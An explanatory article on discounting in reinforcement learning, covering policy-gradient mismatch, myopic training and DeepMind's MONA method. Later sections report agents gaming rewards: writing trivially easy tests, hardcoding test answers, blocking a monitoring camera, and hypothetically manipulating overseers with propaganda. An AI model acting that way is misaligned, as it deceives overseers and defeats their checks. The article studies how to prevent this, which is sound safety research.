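Amit and colleagues first tested the effect in small grid worlds, using 1,000 random environments and a true discount factor of 0.99. With little data, a critic trained at a lower γ estimated the true values more accurately. An ordinary penalty on the critic's parameters helped about as much. Lowering γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. Even coverage matters partly because the penalty equivalent to lowering γ is applied once per visit to a state, so the states with the least data get the least regularization.

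Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on undiscounted reward, with 20 runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes per run. With 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, but with fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for the four-legged robot Ant. Results varied widely between robots, and the researchers recommend choosing γ by trial for each environment and amount of data.

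### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Limited observation can also favor a lower γ. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and made groups of states look identical, so the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. They then searched for the threshold in Blackwell optimality, the γ above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all states looked the same, looking ahead was useless because no action could lead to a situation the agent would recognize as different.

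They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. They tried five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with 10 agents for each combination. Without noise, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better than 0.98, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

In the random problems, the policy could use only the latest observation. An agent with memory can take actions to find out which state it is in, but the benefit may come several steps later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that maximizes expected reward with one that also gives credit for reducing uncertainty. On two tasks that require several observations before a decision, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the planner that gave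 credit for reducing uncertainty had a higher success rate, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. Poor observation is therefore a reason for a low γ mainly when the agent cannot gather and remember information well.

### An easier job for the critic

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested whether noise alone explains why a lower discount factor, γ, helps. They used PPO to train simulated robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with total undiscounted reward as the goal. They set the critic's γ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, and averaged 30 runs. The best value was below 1 for every robot, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score.

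In standard PPO, the critic learns from almost the entire observed return, so a lower γ removes much of the noise. Zhang and colleagues reduced this advantage by training the critic on only the next reward and its own estimate for the next state, but values of γ below 1 still worked better. They then sampled several actions from each state and averaged the results, which should have reduced the noise further. This caused no general drop in performance at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it made the agents much worse on four of six robots. The averages included the critic's estimates for states it had not trained on, so this suggests the critic generalizes less well at γ = 1.

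To separate the effect of horizon length from that of noise reduction, Zhang and colleagues replaced discounting with a cutoff. The critic predicted the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, which required the network to predict the reward over every shorter horizon too, with one output for each. The best H was usually below 1,024, even though there was no discount to reduce the noise. But when the network learned all 1,024 horizons, whichever one the agent used, short horizons lost their advantage and H = 1,024 was almost always among the best.

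Zhang and colleagues conclude that long horizons require the network to learn different internal features, which can be harder to find. They also calculated how well random features could represent the true values in a simple chain of 100 states, and found that the average error rose with γ even without noise. They don't claim that a higher γ always makes features harder to learn.

### The missing factor γᵗ

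So far, a low γ has been a biased but useful way to pursue a longer-term goal. But even if developers want to maximize the discounted return itself, the usual algorithms don't follow that objective exactly.

PPO and related algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They adjust the actor's weights, θ, in a direction meant to increase the expected return. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the correct direction is the expected value of

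Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps t of the episode. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return after the action, so good actions get a larger push.

The discount appears twice. Inside Q, it reduces each reward according to how long after the action the reward arrives. The factor γᵗ reduces the action's weight according to how late in the episode the action occurs. Both are necessary because a reward k steps after an action at step t arrives t + k steps after the start, so the discounted return weights it by γᵗ⁺ᵏ.

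Common implementations keep the discount inside Q but drop the factor γᵗ. Zhang and colleagues call this the discounting mismatch. The table shows the weight of a reward that arrives 10 steps after an action when γ = 0.99.

| Update | Action at step 0 | Action at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for discounted return | 0.904 | 0.006 |
| Usual implementation | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Correct for total reward | 1 | 1 |

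The usual implementation discounts the rewards that follow each decision but omits the factor γᵗ, so decisions late in the episode count as much as early ones. Including γᵗ would waste a lot of data. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps would get 63% of the total weight and the last 500 less than 1%. A developer who wants a robot to walk well for the whole episode has little reason to weight the steps this way.

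Papers that introduce an algorithm are not always reliable guides to its objective. Nota and Thomas examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), in the popular software library Stable Baselines. All eight left out γᵗ, but only one of the papers that introduced them pointed this out. Two papers made false statements about the gradient. For example, the 2016 A3C paper described its update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper acknowledged that such methods usually don't optimize the discounted objective, but said that they optimize average reward instead. Nota and Thomas object that the analysis the SAC paper cites shows this only under special conditions.

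### A two-state example

Nota and Thomas use a two-state task to show what changes without γᵗ. In the first state, the agent can continue to the second state or quit, and neither gives a reward. In the second, it can collect a reward of 1 or leave with nothing. If the agent continues with probability p and collects in the second state with probability q, the expected total reward is pq. The expected discounted return is γpq, because the reward comes one step after the start.

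A separate weight controls each probability. With γ = 0.5 and both probabilities at 0.5, the three updates push on these weights as follows.

| Update | Push toward continuing | Push toward collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for discounted return | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Usual implementation | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Correct for total reward | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The decision to continue comes one step before the reward, so the usual implementation discounts the reward when updating that decision. The decision to collect earns the reward immediately, so its update uses the full reward, even though the decision occurs at the second step. The usual update therefore matches the discounted objective for the decision to continue and the total-reward objective for the decision to collect.

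In this task, all three updates lead to the same policy, because continuing and collecting are best under both objectives. Problems can arise when the same weight controls decisions in several states, as in a neural network. In Nota and Thomas's example, γ = 0 and one weight sets the probability of choosing action A rather than B in every state. At the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and then 100, and B gives 2 and then −100.

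Always choosing A earns a total of 99, and always choosing B earns −99. A also gives the higher discounted return, which at γ = 0 includes only the first reward. But the usual update for the second decision is based on that decision's immediate reward, where B is ahead by 4. The update gives this decision the same weight as the first, where A is ahead by 2. It therefore moves the policy steadily toward B, which is the worst choice under both objectives. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

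### Why the usual update need not be a gradient

Nota and Thomas use the task with probabilities p and q to prove that the usual update does not, in general, maximize any other objective.

If the usual update were the gradient of some objective J, its pushes would be the slopes of J. Increasing p would raise J by γq per unit of p, and increasing q would raise J by p per unit of q. Start with p and q both close to 0, and make four changes:

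1. Raise p to nearly 1. J hardly changes, because q is close to 0.
2. Raise q to nearly 1. J rises by about 1.
3. Lower p to nearly 0. J falls by about γ.
4. Lower q to nearly 0. J hardly changes, because p is close to 0.

The policy is now the same as at the start, but J is higher by about 1−γ. A function can't have two values for the same policy, so no such J exists when γ is below 1. The formal proof uses second derivatives. Differentiating a smooth function with respect to one weight and then the other must give the same result in either order, but here the two results differ by a factor of γ.

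Nota and Thomas trace the problem to the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. The usual update is a weighted sum of the directions that would improve the discounted value of each state. Each state's weight depends partly on how often the agent visits it, so changing the policy also changes the weights. A true gradient of the weighted sum of discounted values would include this change, but the usual update leaves it out.

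In the earlier result on tasks that never end, the discounted value averaged over visited states ranked policies by their average reward, whatever the value of γ. The usual update doesn't follow that average because it leaves out the policy's effect on how often the agent visits each state, so γ still matters.

Despite the proof, the usual update can still be a true gradient in particular tasks, such as those with one-step episodes. The proof also covers only the basic update, averaged over all possible episodes, while full algorithms add other components. PPO, for example, makes several small improvements on a fixed batch of data, and each batch has its own well-defined objective. An update can also lead to a good policy without being a gradient, as in the two-state task.

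### When the usual update still works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the usual update, which drops γᵗ, can still converge to the highest possible discounted return. Their proof assumes that the policy has separate parameters for every state and action, that the agent can start in any state, and that updates are exact, with no sampling noise. Dropping γᵗ changes how much weight the update gives each state but not which action it favors there. Because states share no parameters, changing the policy in one state doesn't change it in the others.

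They also calculate which update is faster in the long run when each state has a single best action. For each state, they divide its share of the weight under the correct update by its share under the usual one, measuring both for the best policy. If the average of these ratios over all states is below 1, the usual update is eventually faster. Otherwise, it is slower or equally fast.

Neural networks share parameters between states, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues instead scale the two updates to remove differences in total weight, then bound the difference between their directions. The bound shrinks at least as fast as 1−γ as γ approaches 1. Under a further smoothness condition, training with the usual update repeatedly comes close to a point where the correct update would also stop. The remaining error in the squared gradient is at most proportional to (1−γ)².

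These bounds are less reassuring for long episodes. The difference between the two sets of state weights is at most 2, but Wang and colleagues' bound on it is at least twice the average episode length divided by the effective horizon. The bound is therefore informative only when the effective horizon is longer than the average episode. For robots with 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, it is at least 20. The actual difference is also large, since about two-thirds of the weight would have to move from later steps to earlier ones to turn the usual weighting into the correct one.

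Wang and colleagues trained neural-network agents on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm, with 10 runs per setting. The usual and corrected updates generally became more similar as the discount factor γ approached 1. At lower discount factors, agents trained with the usual update often learned faster, although those trained with the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings of one grid task.

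### What late steps contribute

Zhang and colleagues also put the missing factor back into PPO and scored the agents on discounted return, the objective the corrected update is meant to optimize. Ordinary PPO still did better than the corrected version in eight of the 12 combinations of robot and discount factor they tested, using Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah.

They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features, even though those steps barely affect the score. To test this, they built a third version with two policies on shared layers. The first policy controlled the robot and was trained with the corrected update. The second was trained with the part of the usual update that the correction removes, which has a weight of 1−γᵗ. Late steps could therefore influence the first policy mainly through the shared layers. This version improved on the corrected one in all eight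 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

In another set of environments, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of all rewards late in the episode, once γᵗ fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.95, this happens at step 59. The agent's actions after the reversal had little effect on its discounted return. Ordinary PPO still trained on the reversed rewards at full weight, and the other two versions beat it by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases.

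This is the clearest experimental evidence that the usual implementation optimizes something other than the discounted return. The agents gave up reward that counted in the score because training also pushed them toward later reward that hardly counted. This mismatch is easy to miss in ordinary tasks because what works early in an episode usually works later too.

### Changing γ during training

Some developers raise γ during training. Amit and colleagues cite Prokhorov and Wunsch, who did this in a 1997 paper, and give OpenAI Five as a later example. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest a reason, which is that an agent that has seen more data can make use of a longer horizon. Such schedules are further evidence that developers treat γ as a tuning parameter.

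An algorithm can also adjust γ automatically. Amit and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, called meta-gradient learning, that significantly improved performance this way. It updates the agent with the current γ and measures how well the updated agent does on further experience. It then calculates how a small change in γ would have affected that result and moves γ in the direction that improves it. The measure of success must not depend on the γ that the method is adjusting, or the algorithm could improve its score just by changing how it counts rewards.

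### What a reported γ describes

When a paper reports training an agent using PPO with γ = 0.99, the number normally describes how training evaluates each decision. This does not mean that decisions at step 900 matter less than decisions at step 1, as they would if training maximized the discounted return from the start of the episode.

The discount factor's value also doesn't show which objective the developers intended, and the code may be identical for either one. If they want total reward, the error comes from the discount in the critic, whereas for discounted return it comes from the missing γᵗ in the actor's update.

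The discount on each decision depends on more than γ. Many PPO implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which has a second setting, λ, that further reduces the weight of later prediction errors in the actor's update. With γ = 0.99 and a typical λ of 0.95, this weight falls by about 6% per step instead of the 1% from γ alone, although the critic's estimates still cover the longer horizon. Zhang and colleagues left generalized advantage estimation out of their experiments because its effect is so similar to γ's.

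Developers also choose between training settings and between finished agents, often by undiscounted score. This selection favors agents that do well over whole episodes, including any that happen to plan further ahead than their γ would suggest. Readers cannot tell from a paper's γ how strong this selection was.

γ still has a real effect on the choices that training rewards. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 300 steps, the usual update at γ = 0.99 pushes the agent to take the 1. It pushes just as hard if the choice comes up at step 600 as it does at the start, whereas the correct update for discounted return would by then have almost no effect.

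## What happens when an agent is trained to ignore all future reward?

At γ = 0, the effective horizon is a single step. If the training discount factor sets an agent's planning horizon, an agent trained this way should never give up reward now to get more later. In experiments, agents learned to do so under some training setups. Under others, γ = 0 stopped agents from learning long-term strategies that they learned with ordinary training.

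### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that influence their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate either by getting better at predicting what its readers will click on or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away improves accuracy only later, so a myopic learner should have no incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues designed a small test of whether real learning algorithms behave this way.

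The test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the agent's own previous action serves as the other player's move. The table shows the agent's reward on the current step.

| Previous action | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

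Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the agent did before, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With discounting, that later 1 is worth γ, so cooperating is better when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent should always defect.

The agent has no information about its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. That policy is too simple to contain a plan, so any cooperation has to come from how training adjusts the number.

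Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. At γ = 0, these agents almost always learned to defect, as the theory predicts.

### Copying the most successful agents

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel to tune settings such as the learning rate. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of agents with copies of the best-performing 20%, including their learned parameters, and then randomly changes every agent's settings a little. In this test, an agent's performance was its reward on the last step of the interval.

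Each agent still learned by REINFORCE at γ = 0, but many now learned to cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, and short intervals give the algorithm more chances to copy them.

One explanation is that copying favors behavior that increases reward over more than one step. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

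Population-based training produced cooperation even when the period T was 1, so a longer period can't fully explain the result. Cooperation also arises because an agent's present and past actions are correlated. An agent that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated a step ago too, which raises its current reward. The algorithm copies agents with a high current reward, so it often copies cooperators.

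Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. Agent A switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the algorithm replaces agent B with a copy of A. On the next step, B also earns 1/2, because it had cooperated on the step before, but A earns −1/2. The algorithm then replaces A with a copy of B, which changes nothing because both defect. If one follows the example further, both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0, so the algorithm starts replacing them with cooperators, and a few steps later all five cooperate again.

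γ has no influence on this process. It determines how REINFORCE updates each agent, but not which agents the outer loop copies.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation in agents trained by Q-learning at γ = 0, with no outer loop. At γ = 0, Q-learning estimates an action's value as the average reward the agent has received immediately after taking it. The agent kept one average for cooperating and one for defecting. It acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. Half of the random choices were also that action, so the agent took it 95% of the time.

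If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, cooperating would average −0.5 and defecting 0, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent often favors the same action for many steps, so it goes through phases. In a mostly cooperating phase, its previous action was to cooperate 95% of the time. Cooperating then earns an average of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05, and defecting earns 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.45. The same calculation for a mostly defecting phase gives the second row of this table.

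| Phase | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both phases, but the agent doesn't keep separate averages for each phase. Nearly all its cooperation happens in cooperating phases, where cooperating earns −0.05. Much of its defection happens in defecting phases, where defecting earns −0.45. If the agent spends 94% of its steps in cooperating phases, more than half of its defections still fall in defecting phases, and the overall averages for cooperating and defecting are both about −0.05, ignoring the few steps when it switches. The agent's estimates then show no advantage in defecting. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

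The balance between cooperating and defecting can maintain itself. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection usually earns 1/2, which raises the average reward for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The agent then defects regularly and earns −1/2 nearly every time, so the average for defecting falls until the agent favors cooperating again.

In three of the first five runs that Krueger and colleagues report, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. In the full set, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, and their averages for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. The other 20 all learned to defect, with averages of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the values in the second row of the table. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original experiments.

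The agent could learn to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that an algorithm with γ = 0 can produce far-sighted behavior by confusing correlation with cause, but it gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

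### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train several agents, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every agent to a different copy after each step. If an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to the next agent in that copy. With population-based training, cooperation even becomes a disadvantage, because it improves a competitor's score.

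In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues moved agents between environments, a method called context swapping. This reduced cooperation to almost the same level as plain REINFORCE, except in a population of 10 agents with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the 30 Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service. A small neural network learned to predict which of 10 types of article a user would click. Showing a user an article increased interest in its topic among users of the same type, and user types that liked what they saw visited more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every 10 steps.

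Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with this method caused larger changes than equally accurate ones trained without it, so better predictions do not fully explain the effect.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies develop different audiences, so what works in one may not work in another. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to ensure for a service whose users all live in the same world.

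### A version of the test for language models

The prisoner's dilemma tests a learning algorithm, so it must be adapted for a language model that has already had most of its training. One could describe the game in a prompt and ask the model to maximize only its current reward, but the result might depend on the wording, and a model that cooperated might have misunderstood the request.

A more direct proposal is to fine-tune the model at γ = 0 in the game itself. An algorithm like REINFORCE should teach it to defect. If it kept cooperating, the cause would probably be something it had learned earlier, such as a tendency to imitate cooperative people in its training text or, more worryingly, a goal of its own that extends beyond the current step. Defecting would not rule out such a goal, because the model may have read about the test and recognized it.

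### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Plain REINFORCE at γ = 0 behaved as intended in the prisoner's dilemma. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by combining steps that would not have been enough individually. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and later do something that the sensor would have detected.

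The usual response to reward hacking is to notice it and correct the reward. Farquhar and colleagues want a method that still works when nobody can recognize the hack. MONA trains the policy π to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a formula, or a model trained on human judgments. The expression has no term for later rewards, so training is myopic, but the approval can reflect distant consequences.

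Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives of an agent trained to ignore all future reward. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and all the later rewards count toward the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the objective for an action includes only the immediate reward and the approval for that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over these two rewards and the state that directly produces them, but over nothing later.

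Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for example by making a bad action look good to a human rater. The theorem also covers only the objective shown in the diagram. If developers added population-based training, later rewards would affect which agents survived, and the diagram would need another path to show this. An algorithm can also fail to follow its objective, as the cooperating Q-learning agents did.

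### Writing tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step programming tasks. The agent first writes 10 tests for a program, each with an input and the expected output, and then writes the program. The reward for the tests depends on whether a fixed copy of the same model judges them valid and correct, and the reward for the program depends mostly on how many of those tests it passes.

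An agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but far too easy. If the task is to count certain items in a list, the agent might test only lists where the answer is zero and then write a program that always returns zero.

A made-up example shows why ordinary training encourages this. The test-writing reward has a tenth the weight of the programming reward. Suppose good tests get a quality score of 1 and the program then passes 60% of them, while easy tests get a score of 0.8 and the program passes them all.

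| | Good tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing tests | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.70 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training updates the test-writing step using the total, which favors easy tests, while MONA updates that step using only the first row, which favors good tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 10 agents with ordinary training and 10 with MONA, using the same rewards. The agents with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and they earned more measured reward than the MONA agents. But their programs did worse on high-quality tests that the agents had never seen. Both groups tried this multi-step hack, but only ordinary training reinforced it. In another two-step task, with simulated loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to use the applicant's nationality, which the researchers did not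 want it to consider, while MONA did not.

It is less clear why the MONA agents wrote good tests. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raised this question with Lindner, who helped develop the method. If the rater cares only about correctness, easy tests should score as well as good ones, so myopic training would neither favor nor discourage easy tests.

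Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is the main reason for the result, but the team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He also considers the rater a fair stand-in for a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds it odd when they are all alike. MONA's success in this task therefore depended on γ = 0 to remove the benefit of easy tests, and on a rater that scored good tests at least slightly higher.

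MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the second step, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. According to Lindner, as reported by Filan, agents sometimes did this, more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and a penalty on long programs prevented it.

The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. In the programming task, one step could contain up to 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Setting γ to 0 stopped the second answer's reward from influencing the first, but each answer could still be a long sequence of connected choices that training reinforced together. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in one of them.

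### Lengthening the horizon

To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which the agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and −0.01 for each step that doesn't put a box in, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for a second box, so an agent that maximizes total reward gains from blocking the camera whenever it has time to push in both.

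Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it was more likely to block the camera. Training counted rewards within the horizon in full and ignored later ones, as with the cutoff Zhang and colleagues tested.

The approval reward in this experiment came from the calculated value of each state under a policy that behaves as intended. Without approval, agents with short horizons couldn't solve the task. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking, but very inaccurate approval led to more hacking than no approval.

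A shorter horizon does not always lead to safer or less far-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns a total of 91, the highest possible, while an agent that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. An action can look good in the short and long term but bad over a period in between. An agent with a short horizon can also arrive at a long reward hack by accident, if preparing for it happens to earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

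The MONA team also trained neural-network agents in Camera Dropbox with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their released data that 91.5% of episodes ended in reward hacking and 7.7% in the intended behavior with ordinary training, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA. The team later started training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behavior. This suggests that the method did more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

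According to Heath, the code for these PPO experiments sets γ to 1. Training under MONA is still fully myopic because the program splits each episode into one-step episodes before it updates the policy, which leaves no later reward for γ to discount. The agents therefore learned only from the reward and approval for each individual action, even though a discount factor of 1 would normally mean that they learned from undiscounted long-term reward.

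### How approval puts foresight back

Approval can make a myopically trained agent as far-sighted as any other. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total future reward expected from the next state under the best policy. The immediate reward plus this approval is then the full value of the action, so choosing the action with the highest sum in every state gives an optimal policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA. Tessler and Mannor's reward bonus amounts to the same thing at γ = 0.

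In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 300 steps, ordinary training at γ = 0.99 teaches an agent to take the 1. An overseer who doesn't discount could give an approval of 10 to each action that leads toward the larger reward. Myopic training, with γ = 0, would then teach the agent to wait. This agent would be more patient than the one trained at γ = 0.99, because its patience would come from the overseer and not from γ.

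Approval can help even if the overseer doesn't know the best policy. If approval reflects the future reward that an expert would get from the next state, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that MONA could produce agents with superhuman abilities, which simple imitation of the expert could not.

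But agents trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than agents trained successfully in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a system that learned to play Go. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that top players first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Human overseers would probably not have approved of that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

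### Approval based on real outcomes

An overseer who waits to see what an action leads to before approving it can undo the benefit of myopic training. If the overseer watches the rest of the episode and uses the total later reward as approval, the sum of immediate reward and approval is the ordinary undiscounted return. Training is still formally myopic, but it reinforces the same strategies as training at γ = 1.

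Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version in the loan task. After the agent's first action, a frozen model completed the task, and the result determined the approval. Because the model was frozen, the agent could not develop a joint strategy with its own future versions. But it could still learn first actions that led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

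They describe a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer must foresee why an action helps |
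| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may predict a high reward without revealing that the reward comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task and observes the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | The same incentives as ordinary training |

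Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

Heath began testing how well MONA works when the approval comes from a learned model. In Camera Dropbox, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of behavior, one to estimate the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior and the other to estimate the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval reward was the difference between the two estimates.

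In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. This is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task properly, but it might also bring back the hacking.

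### Can myopic training still teach long-term plans?

Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments against myopic training*, a 2020 post that Farquhar and colleagues cite, that an agent trained to ignore future reward can still learn to plan ahead. His argument concerns agents trained on an overseer's approval. To give useful approval, the overseer has to judge how much an action contributes to good outcomes later, so an agent that learns to predict this approval accurately must also learn which actions lead to those outcomes. If long-term planning helps an ordinary agent get reward, it also helps a myopically trained agent find the actions its overseer will rate highly.

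Ngo supports this with a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, with no other reward. For any γ, one can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An optimal Q-function must equal the immediate reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. If M is that Q-function, adding γ · max M(s′, a′) to R gives back M(s, a), so the condition holds. Ordinary training with reward R therefore has the same best policy as myopic training with approval M.

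The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its feedback. If it can, myopic training seems to have an advantage, because it doesn't reinforce steps that prepare for later interference. Ngo doubts that this matters much for tampering with the training software, because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. If it tampers, it probably already intended to, so it's more important to stop it from developing that intention.

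Ngo thinks myopic training may also fail to prevent an agent from manipulating its overseer. In Filan's example, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the system is working toward a book full of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer might find the imagined propaganda persuasive or expect the book to sell well. Either way, the first paragraph gets a high rating, and training reinforces the plan behind it.

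An overseer might not be able to imagine the later paragraphs in enough detail to be persuaded by them, but Ngo argues that such an overseer also couldn't train the system to do other work that depends on details many steps ahead. For example, someone who approves rocket parts months before assembly needs to predict precisely how they will fit together. Ngo therefore expects that overseers good enough to train highly capable agents will also be open to manipulation, and that myopic training gives up the advantage of seeing real results without making agents much safer.

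Defenders of myopic training accept that it need not produce an agent that thinks only about the present. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained to predict one token at a time. They also warn that if developers give a model a stable character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes makes long-term goals more likely if the training aims to produce long-term optimization.

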